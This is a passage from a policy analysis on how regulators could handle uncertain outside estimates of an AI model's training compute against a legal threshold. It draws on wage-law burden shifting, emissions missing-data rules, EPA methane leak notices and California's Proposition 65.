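The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company employed about 1,200 people in a Michigan plant a quarter of a mile long. Before each shift, workers had 14 minutes to punch a time clock, walk to their benches and get ready, for example by putting on aprons, greasing their arms and sharpening tools. The company paid them only from the first quarter hour after they punched in until the last quarter hour before they punched out. A worker who punched in at 6:46, took lunch from 12:14 to 12:46 and left at 4:14 was paid for eight hours, 56 minutes less than the clock showed.

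Seven workers and their union sued for overtime. They couldn't rely on the time clocks alone, which showed when people arrived but not when they started work. About 200 people shared each clock and only 25 a minute could use it, so the first person in line punched in at least eight minutes before the last. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* (2015), filed in a later case, eight employees testified about the work of roughly 300. A federal appeals court ruled that an estimated average of the overtime wasn't enough and dismissed the claim.

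That ruling was overturned by the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), which set out three steps for cases where the employer's records are missing or inadequate:

1. The workers must prove that they did work for which the employer didn't properly pay them.
2. They must produce enough evidence to show the amount of that work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
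3. The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount, or evidence that the workers' inference is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court can award damages that are only approximate.

The Court reasoned that the employer has the legal duty to keep the records and is best placed to know the facts, while workers seldom keep records of their own. Dismissing their claims as imprecise would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records". An honest mistake about what counts as work does not excuse the employer, because the employer still had the benefit of the work.

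The third step gives the employer a burden of production. This burden is lighter than the one the tax presumption creates, under which the taxpayer usually has to persuade the court that the figure is wrong. The workers also have to do more than the IRS before their estimate has any legal effect, because they must first prove that the unpaid work happened.

The pottery workers failed to prove part of their claim. The trial judge had thought it unlikely that people paid by the piece would stand ready at their benches without starting, so he devised a formula for the extra production time and awarded $2,415.74. The Supreme Court rejected the formula because the evidence supported a finding that production began on schedule. It also refused to count waiting time, because the workers hadn't shown that they were required to spend it at the plant. The relaxed rule helped them only with walking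 and preparation, which they had certainly done, although the number of minutes was uncertain. The Court explained that the ban on speculative damages applies when "the fact of damage is itself uncertain", whereas here only the amount of damage was uncertain.

Justice Burton, dissenting, thought it futile to make employers record a few minutes of apron-tying, and unfair to penalise them for not doing it. He added that the workers knew better than the company how they had spent those minutes. Congress partly agreed, and in 1947 it excluded much walking and preparation time from paid work, but the three steps remained in force. Burton's objection is weaker for training compute, because the developer knows far more about it than anyone else and cloud companies already log chip use for billing.

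### Eighteen minutes at the pork plant

Seventy years later, the Supreme Court applied *Mt. Clemens* to a case where the estimate could also decide whether the employer owed a worker anything. Tyson Foods ran a pork-processing plant in Storm Lake, Iowa, and paid production workers from the time the first hog reached their station until the last one left it. Some also got a few extra minutes' pay for putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson never recorded how long this took, although the Department of Labor had told meatpacking companies in 2001 to record the actual time.

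The workers sued on behalf of a class of 3,344 people. Their first expert, Kenneth Mericle, used 744 video observations to estimate the average time spent on gear and walking. He got 21.25 minutes a day on the slaughter floor and 18 minutes on the processing floor. A second expert, Liesl Fox, added these averages to Tyson's own records of paid hours and calculated how much overtime each worker was owed. The workers claimed about $6.7 million.

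*The Triangle of Law and the Role of Evidence in Class Action* (Gelbach, 2017) describes how Tyson fought the estimate. Tyson cross-examined both experts closely but didn't object to admitting their evidence, and it never called the expert it had hired to testify about a competing study. The jury awarded $2.9 million, less than the estimate. Roughly half of the reduction came from its finding that changing gear around meal breaks didn't count as paid work. The jury apparently didn't accept the rest of the estimate in full either.

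Suppose a worker on the processing floor was paid for 39 hours over five shifts. At the average of 18 minutes a shift, she worked another 90 minutes, for a total of 40.5 hours, so Tyson owes her half an hour of overtime. If she needed only 10 minutes a shift, she worked 39 hours and 50 minutes, and Tyson owes her no overtime. For a colleague already paid for 40 hours, the average affects only how much Tyson owes.

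Small errors in the estimate also matter more near the threshold. If the true average was 10% lower, at 16.2 minutes, the first worker's overtime falls by 30%, from 30 minutes to 21.

### What the majority and the dissent made of averages

The Supreme Court upheld the class action by six votes to two in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). The majority's test, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2016), is whether a reasonable jury could have relied on the sample to find the hours worked if each employee had sued alone. If so, the employees can also use the sample together. *Supreme Court Affirms Class Certification Based on Representative and Statistical Evidence* (2016), a summary from the consumer-law publisher NCLC, notes that the Court set no general rule for or against statistical evidence. Whether such evidence can be used depends on its purpose and on what the claim requires.

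The majority contrasted the case with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), where the plaintiffs wanted to use sample evidence to make up for the lack of a common company policy. That evidence would have been little use to any one plaintiff, but Mericle's videos showed people in the same plant doing similar tasks. An estimate of Model M's compute based on its own chips has the same advantage over one based on other developers' spending.

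Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, objected that *Mt. Clemens* had relaxed the proof of damages only after the workers had proved a violation. In *Tyson*, adding an average to a worker's hours could establish the violation itself by pushing the total past 40. According to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Tyson Foods Update*, Thomas also thought the ruling gave employers an "untenable choice" between tracking any time that workers might later sue over and defending themselves against averages that hide the differences between workers.

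The objection about averages is a good one, and collecting more videos doesn't answer it. Suppose workers' usual times follow a bell curve around 18 minutes with a standard deviation of 5. A few hundred observations would give the average to within about half a minute. But if 100 workers were each paid for 39 hours over five shifts, applying the average would put all of them over 40 hours, even though about 12 would need less than 12 minutes a shift and so wouldn't reach 40.

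Gelbach, who had joined a brief supporting the workers, replies that nobody could have supplied better evidence. Even if every worker had testified, each could have described only how long the routine usually took, which varies because people are slower when tired or ill. Tyson had used time studies to decide how many extra minutes to pay for. Gelbach also argues that the *Mt. Clemens* passage on uncertain damage didn't settle the point, because the workers in that case all claimed at least 40 hours anyway. But he accepts that such an estimate becomes irrelevant once the court has reliable direct evidence. That makes his defence of averages less useful to M's regulator, because a record of M's training compute very probably exists.

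It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond missing wage records. Thomas accused the majority of inventing a special, relaxed rule for wage cases. Chief Justice Roberts, who joined the majority, replied that "just and reasonable inference" is the standard that would apply in any case. If Roberts is right, a regulator could offer a sound outside estimate even where no law required the developer to keep records. The estimate would then have to be convincing without relying on any fault by the developer.

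### Who got the money

Roberts also worried about how to divide the award. The jury had awarded a sum of money without saying how many minutes it thought the work took, so nobody could tell which workers those minutes had put over 40 hours a week. The Supreme Court left that problem to the trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa, which solved it seven months later in *Bouaphakeo v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* The court divided the award only among workers whose recorded hours had passed 40 without Mericle's estimated minutes, and only for the weeks when they did. By agreement, workers owed less than $50 got nothing.

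| Group | Workers | Share of the award |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 hours on Tyson's own records | 2,722 | Yes |
| Over 40 hours on Tyson's own records, but owed less than $50 | 338 | None |
| Over 40 hours only with the added minutes, and owed less than $50 | 61 | None |
| Under 40 hours even with the added minutes | 223 | None |

So the averages helped decide how much each worker received, but no worker who was paid needed them to cross the 40-hour threshold. Little of the money came from weeks that needed the averages to pass 40 hours anyway. With meal breaks removed, Fox's total was about $4.75 million, of which $4.5 million came from weeks already over 40 hours. Tyson wanted a new trial because of the remaining uncertainty, but the court refused. It held that Tyson had caused the problem by not keeping records and by opposing a separate trial stage for damages, though Tyson disputed that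 it had opposed one.

*Tyson* is therefore weaker support for a compute estimate than it first appears. The majority allowed evidence that could settle whether someone had crossed a threshold, but the final award did not depend on it for that. M's regulator has to use the estimate that way because no other record puts M above 10^25 FLOP. If M is below the threshold, there is no violation to measure.

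### Control of the evidence doesn't raise the standard

Missing records can change who has to produce evidence, and workers have also argued that an employer's control of the evidence should change how sure a court must be. EMD, a food distributor near Washington, D.C., didn't deny that its sales representatives worked more than 40 hours a week without overtime pay, but argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom the Act exempts. The employer has to prove an exemption. The lower courts required clear and convincing evidence, and EMD lost because the representatives mostly carried out sales that had already been agreed.

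The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the higher standard in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) and sent the case back. It listed three situations that can justify departing from a preponderance of the evidence in a civil case: a statute requires a higher standard; the Constitution requires one, as in *Addington*, the case on committing people to mental hospitals; or the government is taking unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking their citizenship.

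The representatives argued that employers control much of the evidence and that workers may have low incomes. The Court answered that both are also true in job discrimination cases, which use the ordinary standard. By the same reasoning, a US court wouldn't make M's developer prove with 75% confidence that M is under the threshold just because the developer has the chip records. A legislature would have to write that standard into the law.

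The ruling doesn't help the developer demand more certainty from a regulator either. The Court's examples of cases under the ordinary standard of proof include a government suit for a civil penalty, so the prospect of a fine doesn't normally raise the standard.

### Do AI laws require a record of compute?

The shift in the burden of proof in *Mt. Clemens* depends on the employer having had a duty to keep records before the dispute. Without that duty, a missing record may be nobody's fault, and the argument that an employer shouldn't profit from breaking the law doesn't apply. Similarly, taxpayers who didn't keep the required records can't shift the burden of proof to the IRS.

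The EU comes closest to imposing this duty for compute. The Commission's guidelines on documenting estimates are not binding, but Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP. The duty applies both below and above 10^25 FLOP, so a provider with no figure at all is in breach either way. A court could reasonably apply the *Mt. Clemens* argument to such a provider, although the Act doesn't say that an outside estimate can replace the missing figure.

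Two weaknesses remain. First, for open-source models, whether the duty applies can depend on the disputed compute figure. Second, the Act requires providers to describe the compute but not to keep the job logs behind it, so a provider could write down 9 × 10^24 FLOP and delete the logs. *Mt. Clemens* covers inaccurate records as well as missing ones, but someone would have to show that the figure was inaccurate.

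The US state laws give an enforcer less to rely on, because their main duties apply only to developers already over the threshold. A developer that kept no record of its figure and claims to be under the threshold hasn't clearly broken any record-keeping rule.

Wage law avoids this circle because employers must record hours even for people who never work overtime. A compute law could likewise require records from a level far below its main threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. The estimate of 2 × 10^25 for M, with its tenfold error, gives a 98% chance that M is above that lower level, and the chance stays above 90% after allowing for how rare large models are. The regulator could then prove with some confidence that the developer should have kept a record, and would need the rough estimate only to replace the missing record.

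## Power-plant emissions when the monitor fails

A wage court estimates missing hours after a dispute has begun, but emissions trading needs the missing figures sooner. Under the US acid rain programme, a power plant must hold one tradable allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits in a year. Monitors in the chimney measure the gas continuously, and the plant adds up the hourly figures. If an hour with a broken monitor counted as zero, the plant would save money every time its monitor failed. If the hour stayed blank until someone proved the right figure, nobody would know how many allowances the plant owed.

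The American rules, in Part 75 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require a substitute figure for every hour of missing monitor data. The plant's own computer calculates it from a fixed formula, and the figure gets higher as the plant's monitoring gets worse.

### The American formula

The plant first calculates its "monitor data availability". *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines this as the share of the plant's last 8,760 operating hours (a year of nonstop operation) for which it has valid readings. Hours covered by a certified backup monitor count as valid, and the plant ignores anything more than three years old.

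The plant then combines its availability with the length of the gap. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* gives these substitutes:

| Availability | Length of gap | Figure for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile, whichever is higher |
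| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Any | Highest reading |
| Below 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration |

The percentiles and the highest reading come from the last 720 valid hours. The maximum potential concentration comes from the most polluting fuel the plant might burn, so a plant with a very poor record gets no benefit from the readings it has.

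Suppose a coal plant's sulphur dioxide readings average 400 parts per million (ppm), both overall and just before and after a gap in the data. The 90th percentile is 530, the 95th is 565, the highest reading is 700 and the maximum potential concentration is 1,500. At this plant, each 100 ppm corresponds to 0.4 tons of sulphur dioxide an hour.

| Availability | Reported for a 12-hour gap | Reported for a 30-hour gap |
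|---|---|---|
| 97% | 19 tons | 64 tons |
| 92% | 27 tons | 68 tons |
| 85% | 34 tons | 84 tons |
| 75% | 72 tons | 180 tons |

If the plant emitted its usual amount, the true figures were 19 and 48 tons. A plant with 97% availability therefore pays nothing extra for the short gap, while one with 75% availability pays for almost four times what it emitted during either gap.

The cut-offs are abrupt. At 97% availability, a 24-hour gap counts as 38 tons of emissions and a 25-hour gap counts as 53, because the higher figure applies to the whole gap, not only the last hour. This gives the plant a strong reason to finish repairs within 24 hours, but also a reason to lie about when the monitor started working again.

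A long breakdown also moves the plant down the table, because the plant recalculates the monitor's availability for every missing hour. If a monitor fails after a year without missing data and the plant keeps running, availability falls below 95% after about 18 days, below 90% after 36 and below 80% after 73. The missing hours stay in the calculation for up to a year of operation, which makes the next breakdown more expensive.

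### Which way is cautious?

The cautious substitute is sometimes a low value. Plants also measure oxygen to calculate how much fuel they burned, and a lower oxygen reading gives a higher result. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* therefore requires the 10th percentile for oxygen where it would require the 90th for sulphur dioxide. Similarly, if an AI developer had lost its record of utilisation, a cautious rule would assume a high figure, such as the 60% at the top of Erben and colleagues' range, but if the missing record were of how often the chips were serving customers, the rule would assume that they never served any.

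Some plants have scrubbers, which remove most of the sulphur dioxide before it reaches the monitor. If a scrubber broke while the monitor was off, the readings before and after the gap would not show the extra emissions, and the plant could benefit. The plant must therefore keep separate hourly records to show that the scrubber was working. If it can't show this, it generally has to report the maximum potential concentration, regardless of how short the gap was or how good the monitor's record is.

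With those records, the plant can use the ordinary table. Even if the monitor's availability is below 80%, the plant can report the maximum concentration expected with the scrubber running or 1.25 times the highest recent reading taken with it running, whichever is higher. If these are 110 and 125 ppm, it reports 125 instead of 1,500. A compute law could likewise accept a lower default from a developer that had lost its job logs but still had its electricity readings and cloud bills.

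### Uncertainty limits in Europe

The EU's emissions trading system covers carbon dioxide and some other greenhouse gases. Operators can measure the gas in the chimney, as American plants do, or calculate it from the fuel they burn. According to the regulation on EUR-Lex (2025), the uncertainty in the measured amount of ordinary fuel burned can be at most ±7.5% in tier 1, ±5% in tier 2, ±2.5% in tier 3 and ±1.5% in tier 4. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) defines uncertainty as a 95% interval, so even the loosest tier is far stricter than the 30% margin for training compute.

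Plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year normally have to meet the highest tier for their main fuels. An operator that wants to use a lower one must show the authority that the required tier is technically unfeasible or unreasonably expensive. The regulation has a formula for the second argument. The benefit of better measurement is

reduction in uncertainty × average yearly emissions × €80,

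and a cost is unreasonable only if it is higher than the benefit. For a plant that burns one fuel and emits a million tonnes a year, moving from ±2.5% to ±1.5% is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 × €80 = €800,000 a year. If better meters cost less than that, the operator has to use them. For a plant that emits 60,000 tonnes, the same improvement is worth only €48,000.

The operator also has to prove the accuracy of its measurements before anyone disputes them. The European Commission's *Consolidated Version of the MRR 2018/2066* requires it to submit evidence that it meets the uncertainty limits along with its monitoring plan. An independent verifier then checks each year's report. Under the verification rules on EUR-Lex (2021), the verifier doesn't treat the permitted uncertainty as a misstatement, so an operator whose figure is slightly low but within the limit has reported correctly. The AI Act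 has no such rule for a provider whose honest estimate is within the 30% margin but on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP.

### When European data are missing

Under the European Commission's regulation, an operator must fill any gap in its data with a "conservative" figure, defined as one based on assumptions that prevent underestimation. For a missing hour of gas concentration, the substitute is the average plus two standard deviations. The EU system doesn't cover sulphur dioxide, but its formula is easy to compare with the American one. If the coal plant's readings average 400 ppm with a standard deviation of 100 ppm, the EU substitute is 400 + 2 × 100 = 600 ppm for every missing hour.

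The EU rule is harsher than the American rule for a short gap in a good record, where the substitute was 400, but much milder than the American rule for a bad record, where the substitute was 1,500. The EU does put some pressure on operators with unreliable monitors. If a monitor is down for more than five days in a row, the operator must tell the authority and propose improvements.

The part of the EU regulation most useful for Model M deals with an operator that reports nothing. Article 70 requires the authority to make a conservative estimate of a plant's emissions if the operator misses the deadline for its verified report, or if the report breaks the rules or hasn't been verified. The authority doesn't have to show that its estimate is more likely than not to be right. But the article has no formula for the estimate, so an operator could argue that it is too high.

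Fuel suppliers have some extra protection from high estimates. In their case, the authority must consider how much of the cost consumers would pay, according to Better Regulation's *Determination of emissions by the competent authority* (2024). This makes sense, since a supplier can pass the cost of its missing report on to consumers who had nothing to do with it.

The EU also uses conservative estimates to decide which side of a threshold a plant is on. A plant's category (up to 50,000 tonnes, up to 500,000, or above) depends on its average emissions over an earlier period. If that average is unavailable or out of date, the operator must use a conservative estimate, which makes a stricter category more likely. A plant without usable past figures can use the simplified rules for emissions below 25,000 tonnes only if a conservative method projects emissions below that level in each of the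 next five years.

### Too high on purpose

One objection to these substitutes is that they make the official figures wrong, by an amount that depends on how often the monitor fails. If the coal plant is missing data for 2% of its hours, all in long gaps filled in at 530 ppm, its reported average is 403 ppm instead of 400, an error of less than 1%. If it is missing data for 25% of its hours and reports 1,500 ppm for each of them, its reported average is 675 ppm, 69% too high. A scientist who wanted to know what the plant emitted would have to leave those hours out.

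The American formula also does not depend on why the monitor failed. A plant whose monitor was struck by lightning pays the same as one that neglected its maintenance. But a plant with a good record usually pays little or nothing extra for a short breakdown and can avoid substitution altogether by running a certified backup, so the rule is fairer than that comparison suggests. A small plant may find a backup harder to afford.

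The formula gives plants a clear reason to keep their monitors working, but it is harder to tell how much it improved monitoring. The first version dates from 1993, and plants first needed allowances for their 1995 emissions, so the programme has no earlier period without the formula for comparison. Part 75 also requires plants to certify and test their monitors, so high availability wouldn't show which rule caused it.

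### Settling the figure in advance

Neither the plant nor the US government has to prove what the plant emitted during a gap in the monitoring data. They can still disagree about whether a reading was valid or a scrubber was working, but once they settle that, the table supplies the substitute figure. They argue about whether the substitutes are fair when the government writes the rule. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency responded to comments on missing data when it changed the procedures in its *Revisions to the Definitions and the Continuous Emission Monitoring Provisions* (2002).

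A similar table could work for a developer with incomplete records. Suppose the developer trained M on 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days, at an average of 40% of their peak speed, but has logs for only 85 days. The logs add up to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule for the missing days | Total |
|---|---|
| Use an average day for the five missing days | 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Use a busy day, 10% above average | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
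| Assume peak speed for the five missing days | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Assume peak speed for all 90 days because no logs exist | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

With 94% of its logs, the developer would be in the fourth row of the American table. That row calls for something like the busy day, which would keep M under the threshold. A rule that always assumed the worst would put M over the threshold because of five missing days, while a developer with no logs would be well over.

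A default that is too high does more harm under a compute threshold than in emissions trading. The coal plant that reported 64 tons instead of 48 needs 16 extra allowances. M's developer would face the full set of duties even if the default put M only 1% over the threshold. A compute law should therefore be more careful than Part 75 about using high defaults close to the threshold, and should let the developer replace them with better evidence.

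The table also needs more information than M's regulator has. Part 75 applies to plants that are already in the programme, and it fills most gaps from the plant's own earlier readings. Even the maximum potential concentration requires knowing what fuel the plant burns. The equivalent for M would require knowing the number of chips and the length of the training run, which its developer hasn't disclosed. The regulator could avoid this problem with a rule like Article 70, but only if the developer had already missed a legal deadline for reporting its compute.

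## Methane leaks reported by outside observers

An outside estimate can justify asking questions even when it is too weak to prove anything. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied this idea in a programme it created in 2024. Outside observers use satellites or aircraft to look for very large leaks of methane, the main ingredient of natural gas and a strong greenhouse gas. If the EPA accepts a report, the company that runs the site must investigate and reply, even though nobody has shown that it broke a rule.

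The programme covers "super-emitter events", which are releases of at least 100 kg of methane an hour at oil and gas sites. At that rate, a leak emits 2.4 tonnes a day, which warms the climate about as much over a century as 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA has paused the programme and wants to abolish it, but the programme's rules are still a good model of how a regulator can use uncertain outside evidence.

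### From detection to reply

Under the process described in the EPA's overview, *Methane Super Emitter Program*, an observer must report a release within 15 calendar days of detecting it. The EPA checks the report, sends it to the site's operator and publishes it without the operator's name. The operator must start investigating within five calendar days of the notice and report its findings within 15. If the release is still going on then, the operator must send an update when it ends.

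The EPA adds the operator's name once the operator has replied. If the operator misses the deadline, the agency intends to publish the name it reasonably believes is correct, but it doesn't treat the operator's silence as an admission.

An operator must investigate and report a leak from its equipment under the programme only if the EPA sends it a notice. According to the agency's FAQ page, EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* (2024), this applies even when the operator has seen the leak itself.

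### Who can report a leak

Any independent organisation can apply to become a certified notifier, according to slides from NACAA, an association of state and local air-quality agencies. The EPA (2024) explained in a webinar that the application must include the organisation's operating procedures, a quality management plan and the certifying official's CV. To stay certified, a notifier must keep records of every survey it conducts or sponsors. The EPA can withdraw certification from a notifier that keeps submitting seriously wrong data or breaks the law while collecting it, for example by trespassing.

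The EPA approves the technology separately. The EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits notifiers to satellites, remote-sensing equipment on aircraft, and mobile monitoring platforms. Each approved technology gets a control number, which the notifier must quote.

No one has set up anything similar for estimates of training compute. Epoch AI publishes its methods, but a regulator that received an estimate from a less careful group would have to assess the group, the method and the figure at once.

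### What the operator can answer

EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic*, which describes the programme's online forms, gives the operator four main answers.

| Operator's answer | What it must add |
|---|---|
| It has no oil or gas site within 50 metres of the reported location | Contact details |
| The notice contains a "demonstrable error" | Details of the error and of the site |
| It found the source | What the source was and whether the release has stopped |
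| It didn't find the source | How it searched, if the site has equipment that the EPA's standards cover |

Whichever answer it gives, the operator must sign a statement vouching for it.

A notice doesn't prove that the operator broke the law, because the methane may have come from equipment that the EPA doesn't regulate, or from normal operation. According to *Super Emitter Program*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the EPA relies on section 114 of the Clean Air Act to demand an investigation, and on section 111 to demand repairs if the release came from an equipment failure. To penalise an operator for a faulty valve, the EPA would still have to prove that the valve was faulty and that a standard covered it.

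Large oil and gas companies, which report their greenhouse gas emissions to the EPA every year, must also consider these notices when they report large releases. They don't have to consider any other information from third parties, according to the EPA (2024).

An operator's failure to find a leak doesn't prove the observer wrong. A notifier can take 15 days to report a release and the operator can take another five to start looking, so the search may begin 20 days or more after the satellite passed. A stuck valve may have closed by then. But a developer that kept its job logs can still look up its training compute months later.

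### How accurate the measurements are

Researchers can test methane sensors by releasing a metered amount of gas and asking operators who don't know the amount to estimate it. *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions* (Sherwin et al., 2023) tested five teams this way in a desert. The teams detected 71% of the releases, and 75% of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate. One satellite measured a release of 200 kg an hour to within 13%, but two satellites that survey wide areas detected nothing below 1,400 kg an hour.

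Sherwin and colleagues ran a larger test the following year and published it as *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (2024). This time only 55% of the estimates were within 50% of the true rate. The teams correctly reported methane 46 times and missed it 41 times. They never reported methane in the 34 cases where there was none, though with so few cases the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 8%.

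The satellites were much better at detecting leaks than at measuring them. Failing to detect a leak was also weak evidence that there was none, because many of the releases were small and the satellites missed almost half of them.

Aircraft fly lower and can measure smaller leaks. El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Maturity of Aircraft-Based Methane Sensing for Greenhouse Gas Mitigation*, tested five aircraft systems with more than 700 blind measurements. The systems consistently measured releases above 10 kg an hour, a tenth of the EPA's threshold. Four of them had average errors ranging from about 24% too low to 13% too high. The fifth, which sampled the air instead of taking images, typically reported about half the true rate, so it would put a leak of 150 kg an hour below the threshold.

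### A reading just above 100 kg

The satellite tests give a rough idea of how much weight to give a reading near the threshold. Suppose the errors follow the same kind of bell curve as in the calculations for Model M.

| Reading | Chance of a true rate above 100 kg, using the 2023 test | Using the later test |
|---|---|---|
| 110 kg an hour | 58% | 55% |
| 150 kg an hour | 81% | 72% |
| 200 kg an hour | 94% | 83% |
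| 300 kg an hour | 99% | 94% |

A reading of 110 kg therefore means the true rate is only slightly more likely than not to be above 100 kg. The chance is lower if small leaks are much more common than big ones. If each doubling in size halves the number of leaks, it falls to 40% with the errors from the 2023 test and 28% with those from the later one. Most of the test releases were well above 100 kg, so the errors near the threshold may be different, and a good aircraft system would be more accurate.

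Whether the EPA should forward such a report depends on which of its two descriptions of the review it follows. According to the overview, the EPA forwards a complete report unless it finds something in it "to be inaccurate to a reasonable degree of certainty". A reading of 110 kg would probably pass, because nobody could show that it was wrong. But according to the form description, the EPA confirms that emissions exceed the threshold with "approximately 98% certainty". Based on the figures from the two tests, a reading would have to be about 250 or 430 kg to meet that standard.

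The 98% test is a wide guard band in the operator's favour. A leak of 150 kg would produce a reading high enough to pass it only about 12% of the time with the errors from the 2023 test, and 7% with those from the later one. The 98% test seems too strict when the operator only has to look for a leak and fill in a form. Under the *p*\* formula, requiring 98% makes sense only if a needless investigation does 49 times as much harm as a missed leak.

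The EPA may have had practical reasons for caution. A new programme that sent out many wrong notices would soon lose the industry's trust, and the strict test still catches the biggest leaks, which matter most. But a compute law with the same test would prompt very few inquiries. If an estimate could be off by a factor of ten, it would have to be about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to show with 98% certainty that a model was above 10^25. Even an estimate accurate to within a factor of three would have to be 3.9 × 10^25.

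### Error, trespass and private power

Oil and gas companies worried about mistaken reports, partly because the public can see them. The EPA responded by screening each report, withholding the operator's name at first and letting the operator claim a demonstrable error. These protections are reasonable, though an operator may have trouble proving an error if the reported leak left no trace and the operator has no measurements of its own.

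The trespass objection was that activists would enter well sites to collect evidence. But the EPA allows only remote sensing, and certification doesn't give anyone permission to enter a site. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that photographing a chemical plant from public airspace was not a search, so the EPA didn't need a warrant. The case concerned the Constitution's limits on government searches, but it suggests that companies can't expect much legal protection for what an aircraft can observe.

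A harder objection was that the government was handing public power to private groups. The National Law Review reports that the EPA's earlier proposal would have had third parties notify operators themselves, and that many commenters objected because each notification creates legal duties. Under the final rule, the EPA reviews the reports and sends the notices. In a petition against the emissions-reporting rule, the trade group GPA also objected to the EPA's role in judging the notifications (EPA, 2025).

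The change probably helped the EPA's legal position. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a telecoms fund even though a private company calculates what firms should pay, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. By that reasoning, the EPA can rely on outside observers as long as it makes the decisions itself. If it forwarded every report without checking, the objection would be much stronger.

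A regulator could use Epoch AI's estimates to question developers in the same way. Epoch would supply the evidence and the regulator would decide whether to send the notice, much as the European Commission decides how to respond to an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel.

### Paused until January 2027

The programme did not operate long enough to show whether its notices reduced leaks. Marsh reported in a presentation for the EPA, *EPA's Super Emitter Program* (2024), that nobody had applied to become a notifier by October 2024. The EPA stopped the programme on 31 July 2025 through a rule, *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance for New, Reconstructed, and Modified* (2025), that took effect before the public could comment on it. Certified notifiers therefore had at most nine months to send reports.

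The pause lasts until 22 January 2027. The EPA (2025) kept it in place in December 2025 after considering comments. Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Delays Methane Pollution Protections* called the delay damaging and noted that a lawsuit challenging it was pending.

On 27 October 2026 the EPA proposed to abolish the programme. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the EPA cites "legal concerns", questions whether the programme is necessary, and argues that operators already get timely information about large leaks in other ways. The public has until 18 December to comment, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026). The pause ends five weeks later, so the programme could briefly come back into force unless the EPA finishes the repeal or extends the pause by then.

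Operators probably don't already have the information they need. In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (2024), Sherwin and colleagues estimated that methane emissions in the regions they studied were roughly three times what the government's inventory implied. Some operators may have known about leaks that the official figures left out, but a gap that large suggests that many didn't.

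### Satellite alerts in the EU

The EU's 2024 methane regulation also provides for satellite alerts about very large leaks, but it relies more on governments. It requires the European Commission to set up a global monitoring tool and a rapid-response system for leaks inside and outside the EU. The Commission can then ask the country concerned what it is doing about a leak. It cannot make an operator in Texas or Algeria search a site within five days, so outside the EU an alert is mainly a diplomatic request. The American programme covers fewer places, but it puts the duty to search on the company that can find the leak.

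### A notice for training compute

An equivalent rule for AI would let a regulator send a developer any credible outside estimate that puts its model above the threshold and require a signed reply within, say, 15 days. The developer could give its own figure or identify an error in the estimate. An oil company can reply that it searched for a leak and found nothing, but a developer could hardly give a similar answer unless it had kept no records. The regulator could impose a separate penalty for a false reply without proving that the model was above the threshold.

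M's estimate would justify such a notice even if the probability is 42%, the figure that takes into account how rare large models are. A needless notice would mean a few days' work for the developer, or possibly less if it already monitors its compute.

Regulators could also copy the blind tests. Developers would give a referee the true compute figures for some of their models, research groups would estimate those figures from public information, and the referee would publish the errors. Epoch's test of the benchmark method was a small version of this. A bigger test would show which methods deserve a reply and whether their error bars are accurate. The main weakness is that more open developers would probably be the ones to volunteer, and outsiders may be worse at estimating compute for models from a developer that hides as much as M's does.

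## California's Proposition 65, where the business must prove it is below the line

An oil company that gets a methane notice has to look for a leak, but it doesn't have to prove there wasn't one. Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, puts a heavier burden on businesses. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. It is exempt if the exposure is below a safe level, but if someone sues, the burden of showing this "shall be on the defendant" under section 25249.10(c) (FindLaw, *California Code, Health and Safety Code*). This is a burden of persuasion, so the business loses if doubt remains.

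### How the safe level works

*California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, explains that exposure to a carcinogen is low enough if a lifetime of it would give cancer to no more than one person in 100,000. The state publishes safe daily doses, and a business can rely on them or hire experts to defend a different dose. The published dose for acrylamide, which forms when starchy foods are fried, roasted or baked, is 0.2 micrograms (millionths of a gram) a day. Calculations of a safe dose usually start from tumours in animals given much larger doses and assume that risk rises in proportion to dose. On that assumption, each microgram of acrylamide a day adds about five cancers per 100,000 people.

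For chemicals that harm reproduction, the safe dose is a thousandth of a dose with no observable effect. The limit for lead is 0.5 micrograms a day, which implies that 500 micrograms a day has no observable effect.

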